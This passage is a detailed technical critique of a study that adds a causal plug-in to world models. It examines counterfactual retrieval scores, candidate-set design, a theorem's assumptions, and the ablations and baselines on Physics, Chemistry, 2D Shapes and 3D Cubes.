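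We can compare the ways of using them on a single pixel with value $y = (1 + x)z + u$, where $z$ is standard normal and the residual $u$ has variance 0.25. Suppose we observe $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. The exact posterior for $z$ has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, and each possible $z$ implies the residual $u = 1 - z$. Under $x = 1$, the pixel would have been $2z + (1 - z) = 1 + z$.

| Method | Answer for $x = 1$ | Answer if $x$ stays 0 |
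| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample $z$, keep the residual it implies | Mean 1.8, standard deviation 0.45 | Exactly 1 |
| Use the mean of $z$, keep its residual | 1.8 | Exactly 1 |
| Use the mean of $z$, drop the residual | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sample $z$, draw a new residual | Mean 1.6, standard deviation 1.02 | Mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.67 |

The first method gives the correct counterfactual distribution for this model. Using the mean gives the best single guess here but leaves out the uncertainty. With a nonlinear decoder, that guess can also be wrong. For example, if the outcome depended on $z^2$, the mean code would give 0.64, while the average over samples would be 0.84.

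The last two methods lose some of the details specific to the original case. Pawlowski and colleagues note that the decoder's average output is often blurry and that drawing new residuals makes the image noisy. When the pixel variance is constant, their formula adds the change in the decoder's output to the original image, the same calculation as the residual rule for world models.

However, a pixel residual restores a detail only in its original place. If the decoder leaves out a scratch on a pendulum, the residual will contain the scratch but won't move it with the pendulum. *Counterfactual World Models* tested this with simulated images of the boat, using nearly exact average images. The corrected image contained a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat. Estimating the boat's position from this image gave almost six times the squared error of a prediction made without using the outcome.

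The latent code can also lose details. *Causal-Adapter* (2026), which uses a diffusion model instead of a VAE, argues that the uncertainty added by variational training can make meaningful factors collapse. A collapsed coordinate's posterior equals its prior, so sampling from that posterior gives a new random value, as in an interventional query.

A more certain encoder only partly solves the problem. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier deep causal models used almost no pixel noise. With so little noise, the encoder nearly inverts the decoder, and the VAE behaves like a normalizing flow. But if the prior doesn't depend on the attributes, different latent solutions can fit the images equally well, which may affect abduction. One of their designs conditions the prior on the attributes.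 The code is then no longer pure noise, so the model must also compute what the code would have been under the changed attributes, reusing the noise that generated the original code.

Even a perfect inverse would not determine how noise is paired across actions. Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore distinguish inversion, which finds a code that regenerates the image, from abduction, which infers the noise of a stated causal model.

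Common checks on image counterfactuals can miss a wrong pairing. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses three. Composition requires that changing nothing returns the original image, and reversibility requires that making a change and then undoing it returns the original image. Models A and B pass both checks perfectly. In the reversibility check, an outcome of 0.5 goes to 1.5 and back in model A and stays at 0.5 in model B. The third check, effectiveness, uses a separate predictor to test whether the new image has the requested attribute. This check can't distinguish the models either, because their new outcomes have the same distribution.

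### When no noise remains

The answers of models A and B differ by $2e$, so the disagreement shrinks as the noise does. In a deterministic system with a fully known state, there is no noise to infer or relabel, and a counterfactual is an intervention applied to that state. The original Pendulum images are close to this case because the two angles fully determine the shadow. A model that has both angles and predicts interventions correctly will also predict the counterfactual shadow correctly, even if it performs abduction poorly. The same would be true of a world-model benchmark such as Chemistry if its transitions contained no randomness.

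However, the model must have access to the full state. A single picture of a moving ball doesn't show the ball's velocity, so the velocity acts as noise for a model given only that picture, even if the motion is deterministic.

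## How is counterfactual retrieval tested against factual retrieval?

Ding and colleagues (ECCV 2026) test a world model by making it pick the true future out of a set of candidates. In factual retrieval, the true future is the one the simulator originally produced. In counterfactual retrieval, it is the one the simulator produces after the experimenters change a variable and run it again. A higher score on factual than on counterfactual retrieval should show that a model forecasts well but responds badly to a change. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because the two tests probably use different incorrect candidates.

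### How a query works

A counterfactual query starts from a recorded episode, cut off at a time $t_0$. The experimenters shift one state variable by a set amount $\Delta$:

$$do(s_i \leftarrow s_i + \Delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad do(v_i \leftarrow v_i + \Delta)$$

In the gravity task, the variable is a position or a velocity. The default query moves one body by 3.0 along the horizontal axis. The protocol also allows shifts to several objects at once, and small, medium and large values of $\Delta$. Like FlexCausal's interventions, these shifts add to the old value instead of replacing it, but the two are equivalent when the starting state is known.

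The simulator then restarts from the altered state, and its output is the true counterfactual future. The candidate set contains this future and $N - 1$ wrong ones. The model predicts a latent state and scores each candidate by its likelihood or its similarity to that prediction. The rank of the true future is $r_i$ for factual query $i$ and $r_i^{cf}$ for counterfactual query $i$. With $M$ queries, the four scores are

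$$\text{H@1} = \frac{n_1}{M}, \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_M}\right)$$

$$\text{CF-H@1} = \frac{n_1^{cf}}{M}, \qquad \text{CF-MRR} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{r_1^{cf}} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_M^{cf}}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_1^{cf}$ are the numbers of factual and counterfactual queries in which the true future ranks first. Ding and colleagues report factual scores for predictions 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead, but they report counterfactual scores only for what they call the counterfactual step.

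A run uses at most 2,000 counterfactual queries by default. The gravity task probably used far fewer, because every CF-H@1 score in its main comparison is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 queries. A score of 10.5% would then mean 21 correct answers, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

### A ranking by hand

Suppose the latent state is just the position of one body, and the query shifts that body 3 units to the right. The body ends at $(2, 1)$ without the shift and at $(5, 1)$ with it. The model underestimates the effect of the shift and predicts $(3, 1)$.

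| Candidate | Latent state | Distance from prediction | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered future of the same episode | $(2, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| True counterfactual future | $(5, 1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Future from another episode | $(3, 4)$ | 3 | 3 |
| Future from another episode | $(6, 5)$ | 5 | 4 |

This query adds 0 to the sum for CF-H@1 and $1/2$ to the sum for CF-MRR. If three more queries had ranks of 1, 2 and 4, CF-H@1 would be 25% and CF-MRR would be $(0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 56.25\%$.

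The result depends heavily on the candidates. If we remove the unaltered future, the same prediction ranks first.

The rank also ignores the size of the error. A prediction of $(9, 1)$ misses the true future by 4 units, twice as far as before, but the true future ranks first because every other candidate is further from the prediction. If the unaltered future is the only other candidate, a model gets full credit for moving the body more than halfway to the right place.

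### The four tasks

Three of the four tasks, and the use of these scores for world models, come from *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019), which introduced a model called C-SWM. The paper took the scores from link prediction, where a model completes facts in a database, to judge predictions directly in latent space, without a decoder. In one comparison, the pixel errors of two models differed by several orders of magnitude, even though the worse model often still had several objects in the right place after many steps.

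The wrong answers in this original test are the states at the same time step in all the other episodes, according to *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models* (2022). Kipf and colleagues had 1,000 test episodes for the gravity task, so a random guess would have been right 0.1% of the time.

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) added Chemistry, a task that lets the experimenter choose the causal graph. It also introduced a task called Physics, in which heavy blocks push lighter ones. Ding and colleagues use the name "Physics" for the gravity task, and it has that meaning in the results below unless blocks are mentioned.

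| Task | Scene | What changes the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2D Shapes | Five coloured shapes on a 5 × 5 grid | An action moves one shape by one cell, unless another shape or the edge blocks it |
| 3D Cubes | The same rules with blocks drawn in perspective, so one can partly hide another | The same actions |
| Physics | Three bodies that attract each other by gravity | Only the laws of motion, since there are no actions |
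| Chemistry | Objects whose colours depend on one another along a causal graph | An action sets one object's colour, and its descendants then draw new colours at random |

In Kipf and colleagues' version of Physics, the model takes two consecutive frames as input, so it can infer velocity. Bodies start with a speed of at most 0.5 along each axis, and a step lasts 2.0 units of time. If Ding and colleagues kept those settings, a shift of 3.0 is about as far as the fastest body would travel along one axis in three steps at its starting speed.

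The task or the training seems to have changed. At five steps, Kipf and colleagues' autoencoder found the true future in 97.7% of factual queries, while the most similar model in Ding and colleagues' comparison, before they added a causal layer, found it in 4%. Ding and colleagues' factual H@1 scores for this task are all whole percentages, which suggests they used only about 100 queries. With a smaller candidate set, the task should have been easier. Scores with the same name are therefore not comparable between the two papers, and the low score may also mean that Ding and colleagues' baselines were poorly trained.

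### Four backbones and two losses

Ding and colleagues took their four types of backbone from Ke and colleagues:

- The **autoencoder (AE)** encodes the whole scene as one vector, and an ordinary neural network predicts the next vector from it and the action.
- The **VAE** works in the same way, except that its encoder returns a distribution.
- The **graph neural network (GNN)** has a separate vector for each object. It computes a message for every pair of objects and updates each object using the sum of the messages it receives. Because Ke and colleagues' version does this only once per step, it captures only pairwise interactions.
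- The **modular** backbone also has one vector per object, but a separate network predicts each object's next state while taking all the others into account. It can represent influences that run in one direction only, and effects that depend on several objects at once.

Each type comes in two versions, which makes eight backbones in all. The likelihood version, labelled NLL for "negative log-likelihood", has a decoder. It learns to reconstruct images and to predict the next latent state, and in Ding and colleagues' code both losses are forms of squared error. The contrastive version has no decoder and minimizes

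$$D_{\text{pred}} + \max(0,\ \gamma - D_{\text{other}})$$

where $D_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance from the predicted state to the encoding of the true next observation, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the distance from that encoding to a state from elsewhere in the batch. The first term pulls the prediction towards the true state. Alone, it would be satisfied by an encoder that gave every image the same code. The second term prevents this by penalizing unrelated states that lie closer together than the margin $\gamma$. This loss resembles the retrieval test itself, which may be why Ke and colleagues' GNN and modular models almost always ranked better with it than with the likelihood loss.

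### High ranks without causal knowledge

Ke and colleagues found that a model can rank futures almost perfectly without learning the causal graph. In their first version of Chemistry, the objects had new random positions in every episode, so hardly any wrong answer had the same layout as the right one. A model only had to learn that objects stay where they are to rank well. The models did badly when they had to use their predictions to reach a target state.

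They then gave the objects the same positions in every episode, so that states differed only in colour. The ranking scores fell sharply. For graphs with five objects and five colours, no likelihood-trained model scored above 21% on H@1, even for predictions one step ahead.

The mismatch with control also appeared in their block-pushing task. Ke and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate how close a state was to the target, and then always chose the action with the best predicted result. In one version with three blocks, the results at ten steps were as follows:

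| Model | H@1 | Targets reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder, likelihood loss with fine-tuning | 90.6% | 18% |
| Modular, contrastive loss | 66.1% | 70% |

The modular model's success rate varied between runs, with a reported spread of 43 percentage points. Ranking correlated with control in some other settings, but not consistently. Ke and colleagues concluded that researchers should also test world models on control tasks.

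*Slot Structured World Models* (Collu, Majellaro and colleagues, 2024) notes that scores calculated in latent space have some edge cases. To construct one, suppose an encoder outputs only features that identify an episode and stay fixed throughout it, such as the colours of its background objects. The transition network can then predict "no change" and be exactly right every time, and no state from another episode will match as well.

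Such a model would also pass a counterfactual test if all the wrong answers came from other episodes. The altered future shares the original episode's fingerprint, so the model would rank it first even while ignoring the intervention. Detecting this requires including a wrong answer from the same episode among the candidates, and the unaltered future is the obvious choice.

### One rival that keeps winning

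In the appendix of Ding and colleagues' paper, the wrong answers come only from other episodes. The main text, however, describes retrieval over "factual/counterfactual future candidates", which could mean that the candidates include the unaltered future. The scores fit the second reading better.

On Physics, the likelihood-trained AE without a causal layer has a CF-H@1 of 10.5% and a CF-MRR of 52.25%. The correct answers contribute 10.5 points to CF-MRR, so the other 41.75 points come from the 89.5% of queries that the model got wrong. The mean reciprocal rank of those misses is

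$$\frac{41.75}{89.5} \approx 0.466$$

Second place is worth 0.5, and third place is worth only 0.333. Let $p$ be the share of misses that rank second, and suppose that all the others rank third. Then

$$0.5p + 0.333(1 - p) = 0.466, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.80$$

If some of the other misses rank lower than third, $p$ must be higher. So in at least about 80% of the misses, exactly one candidate ranked above the true future. For the other seven backbones without a causal layer, the same calculation gives minimums between 46% and 90%.

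If the predictions were simply inaccurate, the correct future would usually rank behind several candidates, and the number would vary. Ranking behind exactly one so often suggests that a particular candidate keeps coming first, probably the unaltered future. This is an inference, because the published averages don't identify the top-ranked candidate. It could also be a single future near the centre of the latent space that happens to be close to many predictions.

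The factual results fit the explanation based on the unaltered future. The same AE picked the right future in 92% of factual queries one step ahead, so it could usually identify the episode. In the counterfactual test, it ranked the right future first or second in 82% to 94% of queries. It may therefore have found the right episode about as often as in the factual test, but usually ranked the version without the intervention first.

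If this is right, CF-MRR has a misleading baseline, because a model that recognizes every episode but ignores every intervention would always rank the true future second and score 50%. The AE's 52.25% is barely better than that. Its factual MRR at ten steps is only 8.9%, but this doesn't mean that it handles counterfactuals better than long forecasts, because the factual test has no comparable 50% baseline. CF-H@1 is the more informative score here, since a model that always ignores the intervention scores 0%.

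### How does the model learn about the shift?

A latent coordinate can have any scale. In the earlier example of a factor for distance, 4 metres corresponded to 1.6 latent units, so adding 3.0 to the latent coordinate would move the object 7.5 metres instead of 3. Ding and colleagues' paper is unclear about how the shift is converted from simulator units to latent units.

One option is to draw the altered scene and encode the new image. The query would then be an ordinary forecast from a different starting point, and the model would not need to intervene on a latent factor. With two-frame input, the experimenters would have to move the body in both frames. If they moved it only in the second, it would appear to jump 3 units in one step, and the encoder would infer the wrong velocity.

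The other option is to change the latent state directly, which requires knowing which coordinate to change and by how much. The causal layer can provide this information because Ding and colleagues align its factors with the simulator's variables during training, when those variables are available. A plain AE has no coordinate reserved for one body's horizontal position. Physics has no actions either, so the shift can't be passed to the model as one. If a plain backbone received no information about the shift, it would predict the unaltered future and rank the true one second, much as the scores suggest. The comparison would then partly measure which models received information about the intervention.

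*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) first calibrates the values read from a visual model against verified ones, because errors in scale or offset, or a nonlinear distortion, would affect the answers to intervention queries. It then freezes this calibration before using further interventions to work out the causal graph.

### When the rerun contains new random draws

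In Physics, the altered state completely determines the future, so the rerun is a true counterfactual. In 2D Shapes and 3D Cubes, the rerun is also a true counterfactual if it repeats the original actions.

In Chemistry as Ke and colleagues define it, by contrast, after an intervention on one object, each of its descendants draws a new colour from a probability table that depends on its parents' colours. Suppose an object turns red with probability 0.7 when its parent is green and 0.4 when its parent is yellow. We observe a green parent and a red object, and ask what colour the object would have been if the parent had been yellow.

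If the simulator draws a new random number, the object is red 40% of the time, which answers the interventional question. To answer the counterfactual question, the simulator has to reuse the original random number $u$. Suppose $u$ was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the object turns red when $u$ is below the probability in the table. Since the object was red, $u$ was below 0.7, and with a yellow parent the object would be red in $0.4/0.7 \approx 57\%$ of such cases.

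Even reusing the number doesn't determine the answer unless we also know how the simulator turns numbers into colours. If it made the object red for $u$ above 0.6 when the parent is yellow, the probability of red would still be 0.4, but the counterfactual answer would fall to $0.1/0.7 \approx 14\%$. This is the same ambiguity as in models A and B.

Random transitions should also limit factual scores, because no model can reliably predict a random draw. Yet all eight of Ding and colleagues' backbones scored at least 96% on H@1 in Chemistry one step ahead, before a causal layer was added. These scores suggest that their version has much less randomness than the one in which Ke and colleagues saw at most 21%, or that models can identify the episode from something other than the colours, such as the objects' positions.

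## What changes when a causal layer is added to a world model?

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, adding a causal layer raised the average counterfactual score on all four tasks, by 11.3 percentage points on Physics and by 1.1 to 3.3 points on the others. Two of the eight backbones accounted for two-thirds of the Physics gain. Forecasts five and ten steps ahead worsened more often than they improved. When Ding and colleagues bypassed the causal branch but kept the rest of their training method, most of the Physics gain remained, so the causal structure may have contributed little to it.

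### From observation to prediction

At each time step, the encoder turns the observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, as it would without the plug-in. The causal branch then computes a second version of the state, $\tilde z_t$, whose coordinates are causal factors. A learned matrix $A$ represents the causal links between these factors. A gate mixes the two versions, and the transition network predicts the next latent state from the mixture and the action $a_t$.

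The branch follows CausalVAE's design, including the mask layer and the acyclicity penalty. But it takes a latent state as input instead of an image, and passes its output to the transition network instead of an image decoder. It therefore works with any backbone that has an encoder and a transition network.

Ding and colleagues call the gate "alpha-gated fusion". The simplest gate of this kind is a weighted average:

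$$m_t = (1 - \alpha)\, z_t + \alpha\, \tilde z_t$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.25$ and one coordinate is 2.0 in $z_t$ and 3.2 in $\tilde z_t$. The mixture is 2.3, a quarter of the way from 2.0 to 3.2, so an error in the causal branch reaches the transition network at a quarter of its size. The small weight limits the harm to ordinary forecasts, but it would also shrink an intervention. If a user raised the causal factor by 4 and left $z_t$ unchanged, the mixture would rise by only 1.

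### Three stages of training

Stage 1 trains the encoder and the transition network on ordinary sequences.

Stage 2 freezes both networks and trains only the causal branch. Its objective combines the reconstruction, KL, acyclicity and mask terms used in CausalVAE with an alignment loss, which ties the factors to the simulator's variables. An alignment head estimates the simulator's state $s_t$ from $\tilde z_t$, and the loss penalizes the difference between the estimate and $s_t$.

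Stage 3 freezes the encoder and the causal branch and fine-tunes the transition network. Ding and colleagues feed the model's own predictions back into it for five to ten steps to make it more stable on counterfactuals. By default, this stage lasts 60 epochs at a fifth of the usual learning rate.

On Physics, the alignment targets are the positions and velocities of the bodies. On 2D Shapes and 3D Cubes, they are quantities such as each object's position, and on Chemistry, they are labels for the causal mechanisms, where available. If the simulator also records which object an intervention targeted, training applies the loss to the part of the latent state reserved for that object. Otherwise, training uses only the general structural terms.

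A model with the plug-in therefore learns from information that an ordinary world model never receives. But *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed with a different model that accurate alignment doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about interventions. In a simulated domino scene, one training method read the state from images slightly better than the paper's calibration method, with a squared error of 11.4 against 12.9 (in thousandths). Yet it had twice the error in predicting how an intervention would change the other variables, 10.0 against 5.0. The two methods also differed in which networks they retrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

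### The theorem and its five assumptions

Ding and colleagues state a theorem that every optimal solution of Stage 2 has the same factors and the same graph, and that this graph is the true one. It assumes the following:

- Stage 2 changes only the causal branch, including $A$, and the alignment head.
- The backbone's latent state is an invertible function of the true causal variables, so the encoder has lost nothing that matters.
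- The branch can represent the true equations, and the graph has no loops.
- The alignment head recovers the simulator's state exactly, and a normalization fixes the axes and scale of the factors.
- Training has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss.

The first assumption holds by design. Ding and colleagues consider the second reasonable where factual retrieval is strong. That justification doesn't apply to the contrastive modular backbone on Shapes and Cubes, because even without the plug-in, this backbone found the next state in only about 3% of factual queries.

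The proof compares two solutions that both reach the lowest loss. Both sets of factors must map to the same simulator states, along the same axes and at the same scale, so the function that converts one set into the other must be the identity. According to the proof, once the factors are fixed, the structural losses and the ban on loops allow only one graph.

The result about the factors follows almost directly from the alignment assumption because, as in CausalVAE, the designer made the factors line up with the labels.

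The result about the graph is doubtful. The three-variable chain and its reverse both have no loops and fit equally well once every variable has variance 1, so the Stage 2 losses do not favor the true graph over its reverse. The normalization in the fourth assumption removes any information about direction that the original units might have provided. The theorem seems to need a further assumption, such as nonlinear equations with additive noise, to determine the direction of every arrow.

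Ding and colleagues say the theorem describes the solution that training is meant to reach. They warn that the graph may be only approximately right if the alignment is noisy, the dynamics change over time or training stops far from the optimum.

### Comparing the learned graph with gravity

For Physics, they also compared $A$ with a template derived from the equations of motion. If $f(s)$ is the rate at which the state changes, a short step of length $\Delta t$ gives

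$$s_{t+1} \approx s_t + \Delta t\, f(s_t), \qquad A_{\text{GT}} = |J - I|$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Subtracting the identity matrix removes the part of each variable that simply carries over. For example, a body's next position is its current position plus $\Delta t$ times its velocity, so the template's entry from velocity to position is $\Delta t$.

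Ding and colleagues plot the two matrices and report that the strongest interactions, and their order, broadly agree. They don't claim that individual entries match, and they give no numerical score for the agreement.

$A$ can only partly match the template. Each body pulls on the others, so the template has influences in both directions between two bodies, but the acyclicity penalty allows at most one arrow between any two factors. The template also describes effects from one time step to the next, while $A$ links factors within a single step. Ding and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that a linear matrix only approximates gravity, and only near the state where they took the derivatives.

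### Counterfactual scores for eight backbones

The table gives CF-H@1 in percent, without and then with the plug-in.

| Backbone and loss | Physics | Chemistry | 2D Shapes | 3D Cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AE, likelihood | 10.5 → 41.0 | 35.9 → 34.3 | 65.8 → 67.8 | 39.9 → 41.7 |
| AE, contrastive | 10.0 → 24.0 | 52.6 → 35.9 | 53.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 33.2 |
| VAE, likelihood | 10.5 → 13.0 | 15.5 → 25.3 | 19.7 → 19.4 | 22.2 → 20.4 |
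| VAE, contrastive | 8.5 → 8.5 | 15.4 → 24.6 | 47.0 → 45.3 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| GNN, likelihood | 11.0 → 41.0 | 26.0 → 23.7 | 33.0 → 54.8 | 28.5 → 25.9 |
| GNN, contrastive | 11.5 → 15.0 | 13.5 → 25.8 | 67.1 → 68.5 | 20.1 → 18.5 |
| Modular, likelihood | 14.5 → 22.0 | 28.3 → 29.6 | 62.8 → 68.4 | 30.6 → 30.9 |
| Modular, contrastive | 22.5 → 25.0 | 13.1 → 27.5 | 13.9 → 8.6 | 7.9 → 16.8 |
| Mean change | +11.3 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +1.1 |

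The score rises in 21 of the 32 pairs, falls in 10 and stays the same in one. The losses are easy to miss in the original table because Ding and colleagues print the size of each gain but put a dash beside every loss.

On Shapes, the likelihood-trained GNN gains 21.8 points, and the other seven backbones gain 0.2 on average. On Chemistry, the four backbones that started below 16% gain between 9 and 14 points, but the best one, the contrastive AE, loses 16.7. Only the likelihood-trained modular backbone improves on all four tasks, by 0.3 to 7.5 points.

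Users normally care about the best available model, not the average one. With the plug-in, the best score rises from 22.5% to 41.0% on Physics, falls from 52.6% to 35.9% on Chemistry, and rises by less than two points on Shapes and Cubes.

Some of the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. If Physics had 200 queries, as the scores suggest, the contrastive GNN's gain of 3.5 points is about one standard error. The two 30-point gains are more than seven standard errors, and the contrastive AE's 14 points are nearly four. The Cubes scores look like results from 2,000 queries. If they are, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and most of the changes on Cubes are smaller than twice that. These estimates cover only the variation from the choice of queries, and retraining the same model would add more.

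### Where the 102.5% comes from

The abstract reports an average gain of 102.5% in CF-H@1 on Physics. This is the mean of eight relative gains:

$$\frac{290.5 + 140.0 + 23.8 + 0 + 272.7 + 30.4 + 51.7 + 11.1}{8} \approx 102.5$$

The likelihood-trained AE and GNN have relative gains of 290.5% and 272.7% because each rises by about 30 percentage points from a score near 11%. The other six backbones gain an average of 5 points. The median relative gain is about 41%, and the median gain in points is 5.5.

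Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. Even in the best-known result, the plug-in raises the average across the eight backbones from 12.4% to 23.7%, so the models still fail to rank the right future first in about three-quarters of the queries.

CF-MRR, which also gives credit for lower ranks, improves less. Its average on Physics rises by 3.0 points, again mostly because of the same two backbones, and it falls for three of the eight backbones. For the contrastive modular backbone, CF-H@1 rises by 2.5 points while CF-MRR falls by 9.2. The true future ranks first slightly more often, but when it doesn't rank first, its mean reciprocal rank is now 0.34, close to third place, down from 0.48, close to second.

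The likelihood-trained GNN may be an example of a real improvement. Its misses still have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.47, so exactly one candidate ranked above the true future in at least about 84% of them. If that candidate is the future without the intervention, as the previous section suggested, the plug-in brought the prediction closer to the altered future than to the unaltered one in 41% of queries instead of 11%. In most of the other queries, the model still responded too weakly or in the wrong way.

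### What happens to ordinary forecasts?

Ding and colleagues conclude that the plug-in usually preserves factual retrieval. That is a fair description for predictions one step ahead, but not for longer ones. The table gives the average change in percentage points over the eight backbones:

| Task | CF-H@1 | H@1, 1 step | H@1, 5 steps | H@1, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | +11.3 | +5.1 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
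| Chemistry | +3.3 | −10.3 | −11.1 | −16.1 |
| 2D Shapes | +2.9 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| 3D Cubes | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

One step ahead, H@1 rises with the plug-in in 20 pairs and falls in 11. At both five and ten steps, it rises in 11 and falls in 19. The averages on Physics combine gains and losses. At five steps, the contrastive GNN rises from 25% to 36%, while the contrastive modular backbone falls from 20% to 8%. At ten steps, no backbone exceeds 7% on Physics with or without the plug-in, so the plug-in could lower H@1 only slightly.

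On Chemistry, the contrastive modular backbone accounts for the entire average drop in H@1 at one step. Its H@1 falls from 99.5% to 16.0%, while the other seven backbones change by less than 1.5 points. At five and ten steps, all eight backbones lose accuracy. At ten steps, H@1 falls from 78.2% to 25.3% for the likelihood-trained VAE and from 95.7% to 67.2% for the likelihood-trained modular backbone. Even without the contrastive modular backbone, the average drop at ten steps is 14.6 points.

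A model with a good one-step score can also do badly over more steps. On Shapes, the plug-in raises the contrastive VAE's one-step score from 76.5% to 87.7% but cuts its five-step score from 20.3% to 1.8%. On Cubes, it lowers the contrastive GNN's one-step score by only 1.5 points but cuts its five-step score from 15.7% to 2.7%.

The contrastive modular backbone's result on Chemistry is the hardest to interpret, because its CF-H@1 rises by 14.4 points while its factual score collapses. A model that can barely find the ordinary next state should not be better at finding an altered one. Noise may explain the rise if the unaltered future is among the candidates. A model that ignores every intervention would then rank the unaltered future first and score 0%. If noise made the order of the altered and unaltered futures random, but both still ranked above the rest, the score would rise to 50% even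 though the model responded no better to the intervention. A rise in CF-H@1 is therefore more convincing when the factual score holds up, as it does for the two large gains on Physics.

### Removing one part at a time

Ding and colleagues tested the parts of their method on Physics with the contrastive GNN. H@1 is for one step ahead.

| Version | H@1 | CF-H@1 | CF-MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without the plug-in | 88.0 | 11.5 | 53.0 |
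| Full method | 91.0 | 31.0 | 52.2 |
| No causal branch | 80.0 | 27.7 | 50.1 |
| No alignment loss | 9.0 | 26.7 | 50.6 |
| Gate off | 1.3 | 13.7 | 28.1 |
| All stages trained jointly | 90.3 | 28.0 | 51.1 |
| Training on single steps only | 90.7 | 30.7 | 52.3 |
| No contrastive loss | 89.3 | 29.7 | 51.8 |
| 12 epochs of Stage 1, 48 of Stage 2 | 90.7 | 27.3 | 50.7 |

The full method, with 20 epochs of Stage 1 and 80 of Stage 2, scores 19.5 points above the baseline on CF-H@1. The version without the causal branch scores 16.2 points above it, so 83% of the gain remains without the branch. The other 3.3 points are less than one standard error if the test used about 300 queries. They are also smaller than the effect of changing the stage lengths: shortening the stages to 12 and 48 epochs, with the causal branch included, lowers the score to 27.3%, slightly below the version without the branch.

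The causal branch seems to matter more for factual prediction. Without it, H@1 falls from 91% to 80%, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Better factual prediction is therefore the branch's best-supported benefit on this backbone, although Ding and colleagues designed it for a different purpose.

Removing the alignment loss cuts the factual score, H@1, to 9.0% but leaves the counterfactual score, CF-H@1, at 26.7%, or 86% of its value with the loss. Ding and colleagues infer that anchoring the factors to the simulator's state is critical for a stable latent space. The drop in H@1 supports this, but the model keeps most of its CF-H@1 score while rarely predicting the next state correctly, which is another sign that CF-H@1 can be high for reasons unrelated to good prediction.

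Turning off the gate cuts H@1 to 1.3%. With the gate off, the transition network probably receives only the causal factors, since receiving only the original latent state should give a result close to the 80% scored by the version without the branch. If so, the causal factors alone seem to lose much of what the transition network needs, and the model works because the gate lets the original latent state through.

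Replacing staged training with joint training lowers CF-H@1 by only 3 points. Ding and colleagues describe the staged version as consistently better, but this difference is again within the sampling error.

The full method does less well on CF-MRR, where the baseline has the highest score in the table. It ranks the true future first much more often than the baseline does, but when it misses, the true future's mean reciprocal rank is 0.31, compared with 0.47 for the baseline's misses.

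### Two scores for the same backbone

In the ablation, the contrastive GNN with the full method has a CF-H@1 of 31.0%, but in the main results the same backbone with the plug-in scores 15.0%. The factual score is lower in the ablation, at 91% compared with 99% in the main results. Ding and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and a 16-point gap is too large to attribute to a random choice of queries.

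The baseline has the same scores in the ablation as in the main results, so Ding and colleagues probably copied them. The other counterfactual scores in the ablation are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be with 300 queries or with averages over three runs of 100. The baseline's 11.5% is not such a multiple, so they seem to have tested the baseline and the other versions on different sets of queries.

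If so, the gain of 19.5 points mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the test, and the baseline might score well above 11.5% on the ablation's queries. Comparing the full method with the version without the branch avoids this problem and shows a gain of only 3.3 points, close to the 3.5-point gain in the main results for this backbone.

However, the ablation covers only the contrastive GNN, while the 30-point gains were in the likelihood-trained AE and GNN. Ding and colleagues didn't report results for those two backbones without the causal branch, so the causal structure could matter more there.

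### How fair is the comparison?

Ding and colleagues gave each baseline and its counterpart with the plug-in the same data, data order and random seed, and they describe the causal branch as the only intended difference. But the models with the plug-in also get another 60 epochs of training for their transition networks in Stage 3, and they get the simulator's states through the alignment loss. A baseline with the same extra training and information would be a fairer comparison. The version without the causal branch is the closest to such a baseline, and it does nearly as well as the full method.

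Ding and colleagues state only one seed, 42, and give no spread between runs for the main results. Using the same seed for both models in a pair doesn't remove the variation, because the models have different parts and training schedules. Ke and colleagues found that the variation can be very large. In a block-pushing task with three blocks, their contrastive GNN ranked the true future first in 72.1% of queries ten steps ahead, with a spread of 39.6 points between runs. On the gravity task, Kipf and colleagues report a standard error of 4.7 points over four runs for a similar model at ten steps, which implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs.

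Counterfactual scores may vary less. Seven of the eight Physics baselines score between 8.5% and 14.5% despite their different designs, so chance alone is unlikely to produce two gains of 30 points. But many of the smaller gains and losses might change sign with another random seed.

The baselines may also be weak. Ding and colleagues' contrastive GNN has the same basic design as Kipf and colleagues' C-SWM, and the two perform similarly on Shapes, with ten-step H@1 scores of 96.1% and 99.9%. On Cubes, however, Ding and colleagues' version scores 5.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original. On the gravity task, the scores are 3% and 75.5%, although the datasets may differ. The image encoder may explain these gaps. Kipf and colleagues used their simplest encoder for Shapes and a deeper, four-layer one for Cubes, whereas Ding and colleagues list a "small" encoder as their default. If the baselines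 were poorly trained, the plug-in's gains may not carry over to a good world model.

The counterfactual queries on Physics are narrow too. By default, they shift one body along one axis. The main results give only one counterfactual score per model, so they don't show whether the gains extend to other changes.

### Ding and colleagues' own reading

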